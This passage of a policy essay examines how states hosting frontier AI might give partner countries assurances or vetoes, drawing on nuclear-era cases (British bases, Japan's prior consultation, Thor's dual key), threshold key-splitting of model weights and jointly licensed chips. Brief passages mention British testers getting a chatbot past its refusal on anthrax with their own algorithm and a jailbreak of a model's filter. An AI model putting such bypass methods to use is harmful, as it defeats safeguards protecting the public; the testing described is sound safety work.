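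Allies seem to keep specific promises usually, though far from always. Most partners of an AI host state have no such promise. When the United States cut off allied users in June 2026, it broke no treaty on access to frontier models, because none existed.

### Data centres on the partner's soil become targets

In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates declared that it would not let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters to attack Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and Iran struck the Emirates anyway. Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres there and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and other businesses lost services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, the campus being built in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and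 other users.

The data centres gave Iran more targets in the Emirates, but they don't explain why the country came under attack, since it also hosts American forces and Iran hit airports and ports as well. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the strike in Bahrain was aimed at the support such centres give to the enemy's military. Amazon's buildings served ordinary commercial customers, but an attacker can't easily tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and may not care.

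Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 1986. After American aircraft bombed Libya, Libya fired two missiles towards Lampedusa, an Italian island with an American navigation station. Italy had taken no part in the raid. Both missiles fell into the sea.

A frontier data centre is a more valuable target than a navigation station. It is large, takes years to replace, and may support much of the partner's economy. Hosting the model abroad would avoid this danger but leave the partner dependent on a remote service that the host state can cut off.

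### The partner's infrastructure serves operations it did not approve

Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, has a satellite station that relays signals between drone crews in the United States and their aircraft. For years German governments said they had no knowledge of their own about its role in drone strikes. In 2016 the foreign ministry told parliament that American officials had confirmed the relay. Two Yemenis who lost relatives in a strike sued Germany for failing to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, though it accepted that Germany can in some circumstances have a duty to protect people abroad.

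A commercial cloud makes such use harder to notice, because a military customer rents the same machines as everyone else. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated, found evidence for parts of the report, including Israel's use of AI services and Dutch storage, and shut off some of the services the unit was using. Microsoft had learned what was on its servers from journalists, and the Dutch government was in no better position to know.

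Israel was a customer in that case and did not control the cloud. A host state could do the same more easily, because it can contract with its own developer in secret. It is not publicly known whether the United States has run frontier models for combat operations on machines in a country that objected, so the danger for frontier AI is still inferred from cases involving drones and cloud storage.

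### Access comes with restrictions on a rival

G42, the company that leads the Emirati AI programme, used to work with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. When the American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to keep the technology from being diverted.

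These terms limited Emirati policy towards China, but that alone does not amount to entrapment. The Emirates got chips and investment that they wanted badly, and they still trade heavily with China. A host state also has a legitimate interest in stopping advanced chips from leaking to its rival. The arrangement becomes a problem for the partner if the host adds restrictions after the partner has become dependent, or if the rival retaliates.

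A country can be punished for hosting an ally's system, as South Korea was after it agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, against North Korean missiles. China objected that the radar could see into its territory, and it retaliated against South Korea but not the United States. The Chinese authorities discouraged group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the company that had provided the land for THAAD. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell by almost half in 2017. A country that joins American AI controls could face similar retaliation, and the smaller the country, the less China would lose by making an example of it.

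### The partner's forces rely on the host's system for decisions

Allied forces are beginning to use American AI to combine reports and suggest targets. NATO bought a version of Maven, a command system from the American company Palantir, in 2025. The following account of how this could entrap a partner is conjecture so far. A staff that trains on one system loses the habit of working without it. In a crisis, the staff's warnings and target lists come from software whose data and settings another state can influence. If the partner then wants to stay out of the conflict, it may lose access to the system just as its own borders need watching.

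Two episodes support parts of this. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate, which showed how quickly a supplier can use such dependence as leverage. In 2003 Australia, which had few sources of its own in Iraq, joined the invasion after relying heavily on American and British reports of weapons that did not exist. But France and Germany opposed the war, although their own services also suspected Iraq of hiding weapons. A government that relies on shared intelligence can check less for itself, but it can still refuse to join a war.

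### Why a strong state's promise is hard to believe

Assurance is a credible promise not to use power over another party against its interests. The American strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that even a threat depends on assurance. "Stop or I shoot" works only if the person can expect not to be shot after stopping.

A host state's strength makes its threats more convincing and its assurances less so. A host state that promises not to cut off a partner or use its data centres for war can still do both, and the partner has few ways to punish it. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that major powers were more likely than other states to violate their alliance treaties, as she had expected because they face milder consequences. Changes in a state's power or in the way it makes policy also predicted violations. Even a sincere assurance may therefore fail, because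 the next president may not want to keep it.

Repeating the promise does not remove the problem. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, notes that after President Biden pledged to defend "every inch" of NATO territory, Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. The Poles may simply have wanted more protection against Russia, but they evidently did not think the pledge was enough.

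A strong state can make an assurance more believable by publishing it, so that breaking it would lose votes or damage the state's reputation, by letting the partner see what it is doing, or by giving up some of its ability to act alone, as with a dual key, under which a system works only if both parties act. A partner needs assurance both that the service will continue in a crisis and that accepting it will not commit the partner to the host's side. These two assurances are in tension because the host can most easily see continued service as in its own interest when the partner is already on its side.

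### "Joint decision" over the bases in Britain

American bombers came to Britain in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, without a written agreement about when they could attack from there. In November 1950 President Truman told reporters that the United States was actively considering using the atomic bomb in Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, then flew to Washington. Truman told him privately that the United States would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but declined to put this in writing. His advisers kept the commitment out of the joint statement, which expressed only Truman's desire to keep Attlee informed.

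Attlee's government kept pressing about the bases, and in October 1951 the two sides reached an understanding, which Truman and Winston Churchill published in January 1952. The use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", taken "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The first phrase appears to give Britain a veto, but the second leaves open how the two governments would decide, how quickly, and what would happen if they disagreed. A secret agreement of June 1958 set out a procedure under which the president and the prime minister would speak to each other. The understanding did not cover bombers that took off from anywhere else.

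In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including those in Britain. It informed the British government but did not ask. The alert was arguably not a "use" of a base, but it could have made Britain a target within hours.

The understanding worked better when the Americans needed British airfields for a planned attack. Before the raid on Libya in April 1986, Ronald Reagan asked Margaret Thatcher for permission to fly bombers from England. She asked about the targets and the legal grounds before agreeing. In 2026 Keir Starmer did not let American aircraft use British bases for the opening strikes on Iran, and on 1 March he allowed it only for hitting Iranian missiles at their source. Britain's answer affected what the Americans flew from its territory in both years, but it did not stop the United States from fighting in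 2026.

### "Prior consultation" in Japan

Japan had stronger reasons for concern. Peh and colleagues cite Kim on the late 1950s, when the Japanese feared that American bases would involve them in a war with the Soviet Union or China, and the existing security treaty gave Tokyo no way to influence what the Americans did. The two governments tried to correct this in notes they exchanged with the new treaty in January 1960. The United States would consult Japan before making major changes to its forces' deployment or equipment there, and before using the bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. President Eisenhower assured Prime Minister Kishi that he had no intention of acting against Japan's wishes in such matters.

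The two governments had also narrowed the promise in secret records. One provided that the notes would not affect existing procedures for the entry of American ships and aircraft. The Americans took this to mean that a warship carrying nuclear weapons could call at a Japanese port without consultation, because they counted only weapons placed on land as "introduced". Another record allowed American forces to fight from Japan without consultation if war broke out again in Korea.

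Edwin Reischauer, a former American ambassador, spoke publicly about the port calls in 1981, but Japanese governments went on denying any arrangement. In 2009 a new government ordered a search of the foreign ministry's files. A panel of scholars examined them and reported in March 2010 that the Korean exception was a secret pact, and that the two governments had tacitly left their disagreement about nuclear ships unresolved.

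Loose definitions also weakened the promise. American ships and aircraft left Japan for the Vietnam War, but the Japanese government held that a unit that moved elsewhere before receiving combat orders had not fought from Japan. The government says the United States has never asked for prior consultation under the notes.

The promise in the notes protected the Japanese cabinet from criticism more than it protected the country from entrapment. The secret exceptions covered the two cases that the Japanese public feared most, nuclear weapons and another war in Korea. Japanese leaders knowingly accepted them because they wanted both American protection and something reassuring to tell voters. The notes may still have discouraged some requests that Japan would have refused, and the record does not rule this out.

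### What a promise for data centres would have to contain

An undertaking that "military use will be a matter for consultation" would repeat the weaknesses of 1952 and 1960. A more useful draft would run roughly as follows:

1. The host state will obtain the partner's consent before it, or anyone acting for it, uses a listed data centre to select targets, direct weapons, attack computer networks or collect intelligence for a military operation.
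2. "Use" includes running a model, training or adapting one, storing data and relaying signals, wherever the order came from and wherever the effects occur.
3. The host state will name the operation's purpose and the country concerned. Silence is not consent. An official on each side will be available at all hours.
4. In an attack already under way, the host state may act first to protect lives, but must notify the partner within an hour and stop within a day unless the partner agrees.
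5. The developer and the operator of the site accept the same duties, and the host state will not order them to do otherwise or to conceal it.
6. Inspectors whom both sides have cleared may examine the customer list, the allocation of machines and the usage records.
7. Both governments will publish this text. No secret minute or later interpretation may change it.
8. The host state will not reduce the partner's access because it refused consent or stayed out of a conflict.

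The second clause addresses the Japanese arguments over what counted as introducing a weapon or fighting from a base. The third and fourth specify what "joint decision" left open, and the seventh rules out records like those of 1960. Without the eighth, a partner afraid of losing the service would probably consent to everything.

The host state would object most to inspection. Its armed forces will not show foreigners which questions they put to a model, and inspectors may not be able to tell a logistics plan from a list of targets using logs that conceal the questions. A blanket ban on the host state's military and intelligence customers using the listed site would be easier to check. Their work would run on separate machines elsewhere. The host state would lose some capacity in a crisis, which might be acceptable if it has enough at home.

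Even if the host state kept its promise perfectly, the promise would cover only what happens inside the building. Washington could run the same operation from Virginia, and the partner would have no say in it. The partner's enemies would also have to believe that the site was civilian. Publication and inspection would help remove the argument that Iran's supporters made after the strike in Bahrain, but an attacker who wanted to hurt both an American company and a friend of the United States would still have a reason to strike.

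## Veto: the power to stop a decision, and what it cannot do

A promise to consult leaves the final decision with the host state. A partner that wants more can ask for a veto, which is a right or a technical power to stop a decision others want to take. The value of a veto depends on which decision it covers, whether the partner holds it by right or by physical means, and what happens if the parties don't agree.

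A partner might be able to forbid the use of a model for choosing bombing targets but have no say over when its own service ends. If the veto is only a right under an agreement, the host state can still go ahead by breaking the agreement. A physical veto, such as a key that a machine needs to start, works even if the host no longer cares about the agreement, at least until someone bypasses the lock.

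The value of a veto depends on what happens if no decision is made. When a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution, things normally stay as they were. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia and China objected, but their vetoes could not help them because a veto cannot make the Council pass a resolution.

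The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the general logic in *Veto Players* (2002). The more parties must agree to a change, and the further apart their wishes are, the fewer changes they will all prefer to the status quo. A veto therefore protects the default, which is whatever happens without an agreement.

### Four decisions about one system

A partner whose ministries and hospitals rely on a foreign developer's model could seek a veto over at least four decisions, each with a different default.

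| Decision | What happens after a veto | Who gains most from the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model in a military operation | The operation does without the model or does not take place | A partner that fears entrapment |
| Releasing the model to more countries, or publishing its weights | The circle of users stays as it is | The host state, and partners that already have access |
| Withdrawing the model from a partner | The service continues | A partner that fears abandonment |
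| Retraining the model or changing its safeguards | The existing version stays in service, faults included | Users who have built their own systems around it |

A veto over military use guards against entrapment, but the supplier can still withdraw the service. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that the country has "a veto over American AI" even if it could lose access the same day. Only a veto over withdrawal guards against abandonment, and a partner that holds only that veto may still see the same model used in a war it opposes.

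Partners may also disagree with each other. If Britain had held a veto over the release of Mythos 5, the European Union's cybersecurity agency would have needed British as well as American approval. A veto over changes to a model or its safeguards could also block a security fix. A partner with that power might have refused Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 because it blocked harmless coding requests too, which would have left the jailbreak open.

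A veto also cannot compel action. If a partner's access expires every year unless the host state renews it, the host can end that access by doing nothing, which leaves the partner no decision to block. Nor can a veto make a developer repair an old model or supply the next one.

### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb, 1943–48

Britain once had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. On 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on the bomb. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the text.

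Britain thus had the right to veto either use or release. But the agreement did not say how long the cooperation would last, and the American president would decide the terms on which Britain shared any industrial benefits after the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt tried to fill part of this gap in September 1944 with a memorandum signed at Roosevelt's Hyde Park home. It said full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", as quoted in Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history. On paper, this let Britain veto a US withdrawal.

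In 1945 the Americans asked for British consent to use the atomic bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Wilson announced his government's agreement at the Pentagon on 4 July, and the Combined Policy Committee "took note", according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Churchill had initialled the text three days earlier. Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this was blanket consent, covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

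Historians disagree about why the British agreed so readily. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that Britain was too weak to do anything else, and that its leaders hoped ready agreement would help extend the partnership into peacetime. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argued that Churchill valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and had no wish to object. Hymans replies that both accounts treat British leaders as if they all agreed. Sir John Anderson, who ran the British project, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, all had serious reservations. Halifax went to the American war secretary on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. But Churchill kept most of his ministers and military chiefs ignorant of the project. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister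 that month, later said that he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Nobody can know whether the Americans would have respected a British refusal. But if Ehrman and Gowing were right about British hopes, the veto over use was already weakened, because Britain wanted American help after the war and had no way to compel it. Refusing consent would have put that help at risk.

The United States cut back its help anyway. In November 1945 President Truman signed a statement with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and his Canadian counterpart in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee later asked for information to help build reactors that make plutonium, Truman answered that the phrase applied only to basic science. Congress then restricted the sharing of atomic information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Hyde Park memorandum gave Britain little help.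 American officials could not find Roosevelt's copy, which had been misfiled among naval papers. Even with the memorandum, Britain had no announced decision to refuse, because the United States had stopped sending most of what Britain asked for without ever declaring the collaboration over.

Britain still had the consent clause, and it also had uranium. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain had little immediate use for its half and built up a stock of about 3,200 tons, while the American bomb programme ran short of ore.

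In November 1947 two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, met Robert Lovett, the number two at the State Department, to discuss the Quebec Agreement, which required British consent before the United States used the bomb. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records them as saying that it also required Canada's consent, which it did not. Lovett explained that the British had feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. He planned to get rid of the consent clause and have most of the British ore shipped to North America. Vandenberg supported the plan, but warned that if it failed he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which was then counting on the Marshall Plan.

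The British gave up their veto on 7 January 1948. Lovett described the bargain to Congress's atomic energy committee two weeks later, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). The British delegation had orders not to ship any uranium, but agreed to give up most of the stock. The United States would also get the entire output of the Belgian Congo's mines for two years. In return, Britain got an exchange of information on agreed subjects. Lovett said of this exchange, "We stand to learn more than we give." The parties recorded the agreement in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, so it did not need the Senate's approval.

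Lovett was presenting a deal to politicians and had reason to make it look favourable. But Arneson also reports that the United States later obtained most of the ore and shared less information than the British wanted. Six months after Britain gave up its consent right, American bombers arrived on British airfields, and Britain had to negotiate a say over their use from scratch.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

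Ten years later Britain obtained a physical veto. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), the United States supplied Thor missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead 1,500 miles. The Royal Air Force would own and operate the missiles, while the warheads remained in American "ownership, custody and control". Launching the missiles required a joint decision by the two governments.

Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told the House of Commons that this meant a "joint positive decision" by governments, not military commanders (Hansard, 1958). George Brown, for the Labour opposition, pointed out that Britain would have much less control over these missiles than over its own bombers. During the negotiations, the British had asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear" to give them some physical control.

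*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the system worked once 60 missiles were in place. Each government sent its orders through a separate chain of command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. If either government withheld its order, by default no armed missile would fly.

In practice the British had the stronger veto because they held the missiles, though the written agreement gave them no such advantage. Only one American took part in each launch, so the Americans could hardly have fired a missile without the British crew, whereas a British crew might conceivably have found a way to do without the American. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in every missile. One launch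 officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses. The Americans never fitted Thor with the coded electronic locks they later put on other weapons.

The need for speed also weakened American control. The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the United States real custody of them. Preparing a missile would then have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with them at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only about a day's warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The warheads were therefore fitted to the missiles in May 1960, although the American secretary of state had been warned that one firing key would then be his country's only real control.

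The dual key protected Britain well, but only against an American decision to fire these 60 missiles. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Britain could have kept every Thor on the ground, but it had no veto over the American blockade of Cuba or over missiles and bombers based elsewhere. A war that began with those would have reached Britain too. Twigge and Scott show that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was inclined to use the Thors as a bargaining chip to prevent escalation, yet they played no part in the diplomacy.

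Thor gave Britain somewhat more protection against abandonment than the wartime agreement had. The arrangement would last at least five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. But the British key could not have kept the American warheads in the country if Washington had decided to remove them. In the end Britain itself gave up the missiles, because they were expensive and vulnerable to a first strike. The last left service in August 1963.

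### The Multilateral Force and its missing voting rule

From 1960 the United States promoted a plan to share nuclear weapons with several allies at once. The Multilateral Force would have been a fleet of surface ships with Polaris nuclear missiles and crews from different countries. Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers* describes a version with 20 ships. At first the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles, and later a body representing the participants would control them. Eight NATO members joined a working group on the plan, but only West Germany and Italy were clearly enthusiastic.

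The participants never settled how that body would decide, because each possible rule failed to satisfy someone whose agreement the plan needed. If every member had a veto, West Germany would help pay for missiles that any other member could stop it from using, which would not reassure Germans who feared that their allies would hesitate during a Soviet attack. If a majority could fire the missiles without American consent, that fear would shrink, but the United States would have to give up control over nuclear weapons, which American law forbade. The Soviet Union and several of Germany's neighbours also dreaded any step towards a German nuclear force. If only the United States had a veto, the Europeans would gain a vote on a small fleet but not on the far larger American arsenal.

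According to a US State Department history, American officials wanted the force to bind Europe's defences together "without foregoing control of strategic weapons". A record at the National Security Archive says the Labour politician Denis Healey told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that the real aim was to produce a satisfactory control system. They did not find one, and by early 1965 a memorandum in the State Department files recommended only "quiet forward movement" in the working group, since French opposition and the coming German election left little room for more. The plan faded, and NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy but not vote on using the weapons.

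A veto can assure an ally that a weapon will not be fired without its agreement. West Germany also wanted assurance that the weapon *would* be fired if necessary, which a veto cannot give. A country that counts on a foreign AI system to defend its power grid against hackers likewise wants assurance that the system will be there when needed.

### Splitting a digital key among governments

A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that nobody can run the model without a secret number, the key. It can also use what cryptographers call a threshold scheme to divide the key among *n* holders, so that any *k* of them can unlock the model together but fewer than *k* cannot.

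Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a simple method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives each holder one point on it. The host state gets (1, 11), partner A gets (2, 15) and partner B gets (3, 19). Two points fix a line, so any two holders can calculate where it meets the axis. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder cannot tell which is right. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. Because the dealer knows the key, newer methods let the holders generate it together, so that nobody ever has the whole key.

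ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already does something similar. It keeps the key that authenticates the top of the system in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. Each site has seven volunteers, from various countries, who hold the means of unlocking those devices, and at least three must be present before anyone can use the key. But they meet a few times a year by appointment, and a hospital's AI system has to work at any moment.

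If *k* of *n* holders must act to run a model, stopping it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. One refusal is enough when both of two holders must act, but two are needed when any two of three can run the model.

| Rule for running the model | Can the host state stop it alone? | Can one partner stop it alone? | Who can run it without the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two: host and one partner | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
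| Two of three: host and two partners | No | No | The two partners together |
| Three of three: host and two partners | Yes | Yes | Nobody |

Two of two, the Thor arrangement, protects the partner from entrapment but leaves it fully exposed to abandonment, since the host can stop the service by withholding its share. Under two of three, the two partners can keep the model running even if the host objects. But each partner loses its veto over use, because the host and the other partner can run the model without its consent. A host might accept two of three only if it received extra shares, which would work like a weighted vote and could restore its power to cut the partners off.

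Requiring approval from two of three holders is also more reliable than requiring it from both of two. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder is out of contact or unwilling 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A two-of-two system then works 90.25 per cent of the time and a two-of-three system about 99.3 per cent. Real refusals would not be independent, because a crisis that makes one ally hesitate is likely to have the same effect on another.

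No single threshold of key holders can give every partner a veto over use while denying the host a veto over service. The partners could instead use separate keys for separate decisions, running civilian work on machines that need any two holders and allowing military work only on other machines that need all three. The same weights can do both kinds of work, so this depends on physically separating the machines and checking what runs on them.

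### The copy that the host keeps

Britain could veto the firing of a Thor missile because each one was a single object located in Britain. Model weights are a file, so if the host state holds another copy, it can use that copy to run the same military operation without the partner's key.

Guarding against withdrawal of the service is easier than blocking a particular use of the model, because the partner needs only one copy it can run, with enough chips and electricity, rather than control over every copy. That copy will become outdated, however, because the partner doesn't get the next model through either the key or the contract.

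For a veto over use to be reliable, the parties would have to verify that no copy existed outside the shared lock. Checking that a particular copy is locked is fairly easy, but proving that there are no others is much harder. The developer would have to declare backups, test versions and partly trained versions. Ideally, the weights would be created inside sealed hardware under shared keys, since a locked file would not show whether someone had copied it earlier. Inspectors would then need to look for undeclared work on any large group of chips.

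Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one technique for this last task. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be doing undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The technique is meant to detect secret training runs, which occupy a large part of a company's computing power for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a secret copy would be harder to detect. The model's weights could also be stolen. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels for protecting weights defined by RAND, an American research institute. The third level is the one needed to stop organised criminals.

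Whoever physically holds the machines also has an advantage, as the British crews did. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys and could fake evidence that a machine was running in its protected mode. Neither a partner checking a data centre in Virginia nor a host state checking one in Abu Dhabi could safely rely on such evidence.

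### Shared off-switches and jointly licensed chips

Some researchers would build the veto into the chips, which are harder to copy than weights. In a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance, RAND described "offline licensing", in which a chip contains a small secure unit and works only while it holds a valid digital licence that a regulator has to renew. *Secure, Governable Chips*, also published in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal. Under joint licensing, each new licence would need signatures from a minimum number of governments, say two out of three.

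Such chips stop working when governments fail to agree. That suits a state that wants to prevent dangerous training or an unwanted military use. But a partner that fears abandonment could be worse off than with ordinary chips. The United States cannot switch off an ordinary chip once a partner has imported it, but if the chip needed a licence with a US signature every month, the United States could stop it by refusing to sign.

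A shared off-switch can reverse the default, so that the chips keep working until they receive a stop order with enough signatures. If the order needs two signatures out of three, the host cannot cut off its partners by itself. But the operator of the data centre might block the order, so designers who worry most about misuse prefer licences that expire.

Belfield includes hardware controls in a wider "Secure Chips Agreement". The agreement would start with a registry of advanced chips, then add random audits, and later add features to the chips themselves. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would give exporting states more control over importers, but would not by itself give a partner any veto over the host. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

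Parts of these systems already exist. Recent Nvidia processors can run encrypted work and produce evidence of their configuration, and businesses such as firms that guard cryptocurrency routinely use threshold signatures. The political debate in 2025 concerned a simpler function, locating chips. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. In July, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China, and in August the company publicly rejected both back doors and kill switches. By December, it had built location software that customers could choose to install. None of these steps made a chip's operation depend on a foreign government's signature, and no developer or host state has publicly offered a partner a share of the key to a frontier model.

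### Delay, deadlock and capture

Opponents of shared control worry most about delay. A defender may have only minutes to respond to a cyberattack, and governments rarely agree that quickly. Thor missiles could be launched in 15 minutes only because crews from both countries stood ready on site. The political side was less ready. The head of Bomber Command recalled that he could not get an answer from the Air Ministry during the Cuban Missile Crisis, although one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact.

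The usual response to concerns about delay is a time limit, but its effect depends on whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If a partner has an hour to object to a military use and the host may proceed after that, the veto guarantees only a short delay, and the host can ask in the middle of the night, when the partner is less likely to answer in time. If silence counts as refusal, the partner keeps its veto and the host has to wait for an answer. The same rule should apply to withdrawal of the service, which should continue until the partner agrees to end it.

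Deadlock is most dangerous when the default is harmful. If two governments cannot agree on retraining a model, for example, a known flaw stays in place. A narrow veto reduces this risk. The partner might give up its veto over security repairs but keep it over changes that remove a function it depends on. Someone still has to decide what counts as a security repair. The developer knows the most about the repairs but has an interest in defining the term broadly.

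Emergency exceptions make the same difficulty worse. Washington presented its June 2026 order as a response to a security risk, so an exception that let the host alone judge security risks would have allowed it. A better exception would let the host suspend a model for 72 hours, after which service to the partner would resume unless the partner agreed to an extension. Under that rule, the controls would have lapsed for the partner on 15 June instead of 30 June. But if the flaw had been as serious as the administration claimed, the host would have had to resume serving a dangerous model. The host could reasonably insist on restoring access only to the partner's government and essential services, under close monitoring. As long as the host or its developer runs the servers, the partner's veto remains a veto by right.

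The last objection is that one partner may use its veto to demand something in return for its consent. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to approve. Turkey withheld its approval until January 2024, and within days the United States government approved a sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey had long wanted. A rival power could also pressure the weakest veto holder.

A two-of-three rule prevents any single partner from blocking a decision, but it also means the host needs only one partner's cooperation. The host can run the model over partner B's objections if partner A agrees, and it can cut off the service if it persuades either partner to withhold its share. If one partner depends on the host for its defence, that partner's key may therefore give the other very little protection.

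## Consultation and testing: being informed without having a vote

Few host states will give a partner a key or a veto. They are more willing to brief the partner, let it test a new model or promise to consult it before acting. The host still makes the decision, which the partner hopes to influence with well-informed arguments. NATO has had such an arrangement for nuclear weapons since 1967, and Britain has built one for AI since 2023.

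### The Nuclear Planning Group

In 1965, as the plan for a jointly owned Multilateral Force was failing, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed that a small group of allied defence ministers study nuclear planning together. This became known as a move from "hardware" (shared weapons) to "software" (shared planning). NATO ministers agreed in December 1966 to set up the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington the following April. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members took turns in the remaining three. France has never joined.

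American officials briefed the ministers on the two superpowers' missile forces, on missile defences, and on the thousands of short-range nuclear warheads that the United States kept in Europe. Many of the ministers had known little about the warheads stored in their own countries. The historian Timothy Sayle argues in *A Nuclear Education* (2020) that McNamara meant the group to teach. McNamara doubted that short-range nuclear weapons could save West Germany from an invasion without destroying it. He expected ministers who studied the plans to agree with him, so the briefings were also a way for the United States to persuade its allies.

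The partners drafted some of NATO's nuclear guidelines. Denis Healey for Britain and Gerhard Schröder for West Germany (the defence minister, not the later chancellor) led work on guidelines for the first use of nuclear weapons in a European war, which NATO adopted in late 1969. Under these guidelines, first use was mainly a signal to make the Soviet Union stop, rather than a way to win a battle. Separate guidelines on consultation gave special weight to a country's views if the weapons were to be launched from its territory or land on it. But since 1962 the United States had promised only to consult "time and circumstances permitting", and the president alone could release American warheads, so the ministers never had a vote on firing one.

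Historians generally credit NATO's Nuclear Planning Group with calming the quarrel over nuclear sharing, especially with West Germany, which made it easier to conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its effect on American war plans is harder to establish. Ivo Daalder, in *The Nature and Practice of Flexible Response* (1991), attributes much of NATO's agreement on strategy to wording vague enough for governments with different ideas about deterrence to accept. The group's ministers spent years on what NATO should do if its first use of nuclear weapons failed to stop an attack, and agreed on general guidelines only in 1986.

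The allies had more influence when the United States needed their territory. In the late 1970s European governments worried about new Soviet missiles aimed at them, but many American officials saw no military need for new missiles in Europe. Senior officials under the group prepared a response. In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in five European countries and to offer Moscow talks on limiting them. Each of the five governments had to agree to host the missiles.

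On 23 March 1983, by contrast, President Reagan announced a ballistic missile defence programme that required no other country's territory. The group's ministers were meeting in Portugal that day, and allied governments had little more than a few hours' notice.

### What the British testers see

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of new models and measures what they could help a criminal or a hostile state do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

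Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers, as Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had tested more than 30 models by then. No British law requires developers to give it access. In 2024 AISI announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, but this did not stop the White House from intervening two years later.

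The institute has nevertheless had early access to some models. Four days after the June directive, a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

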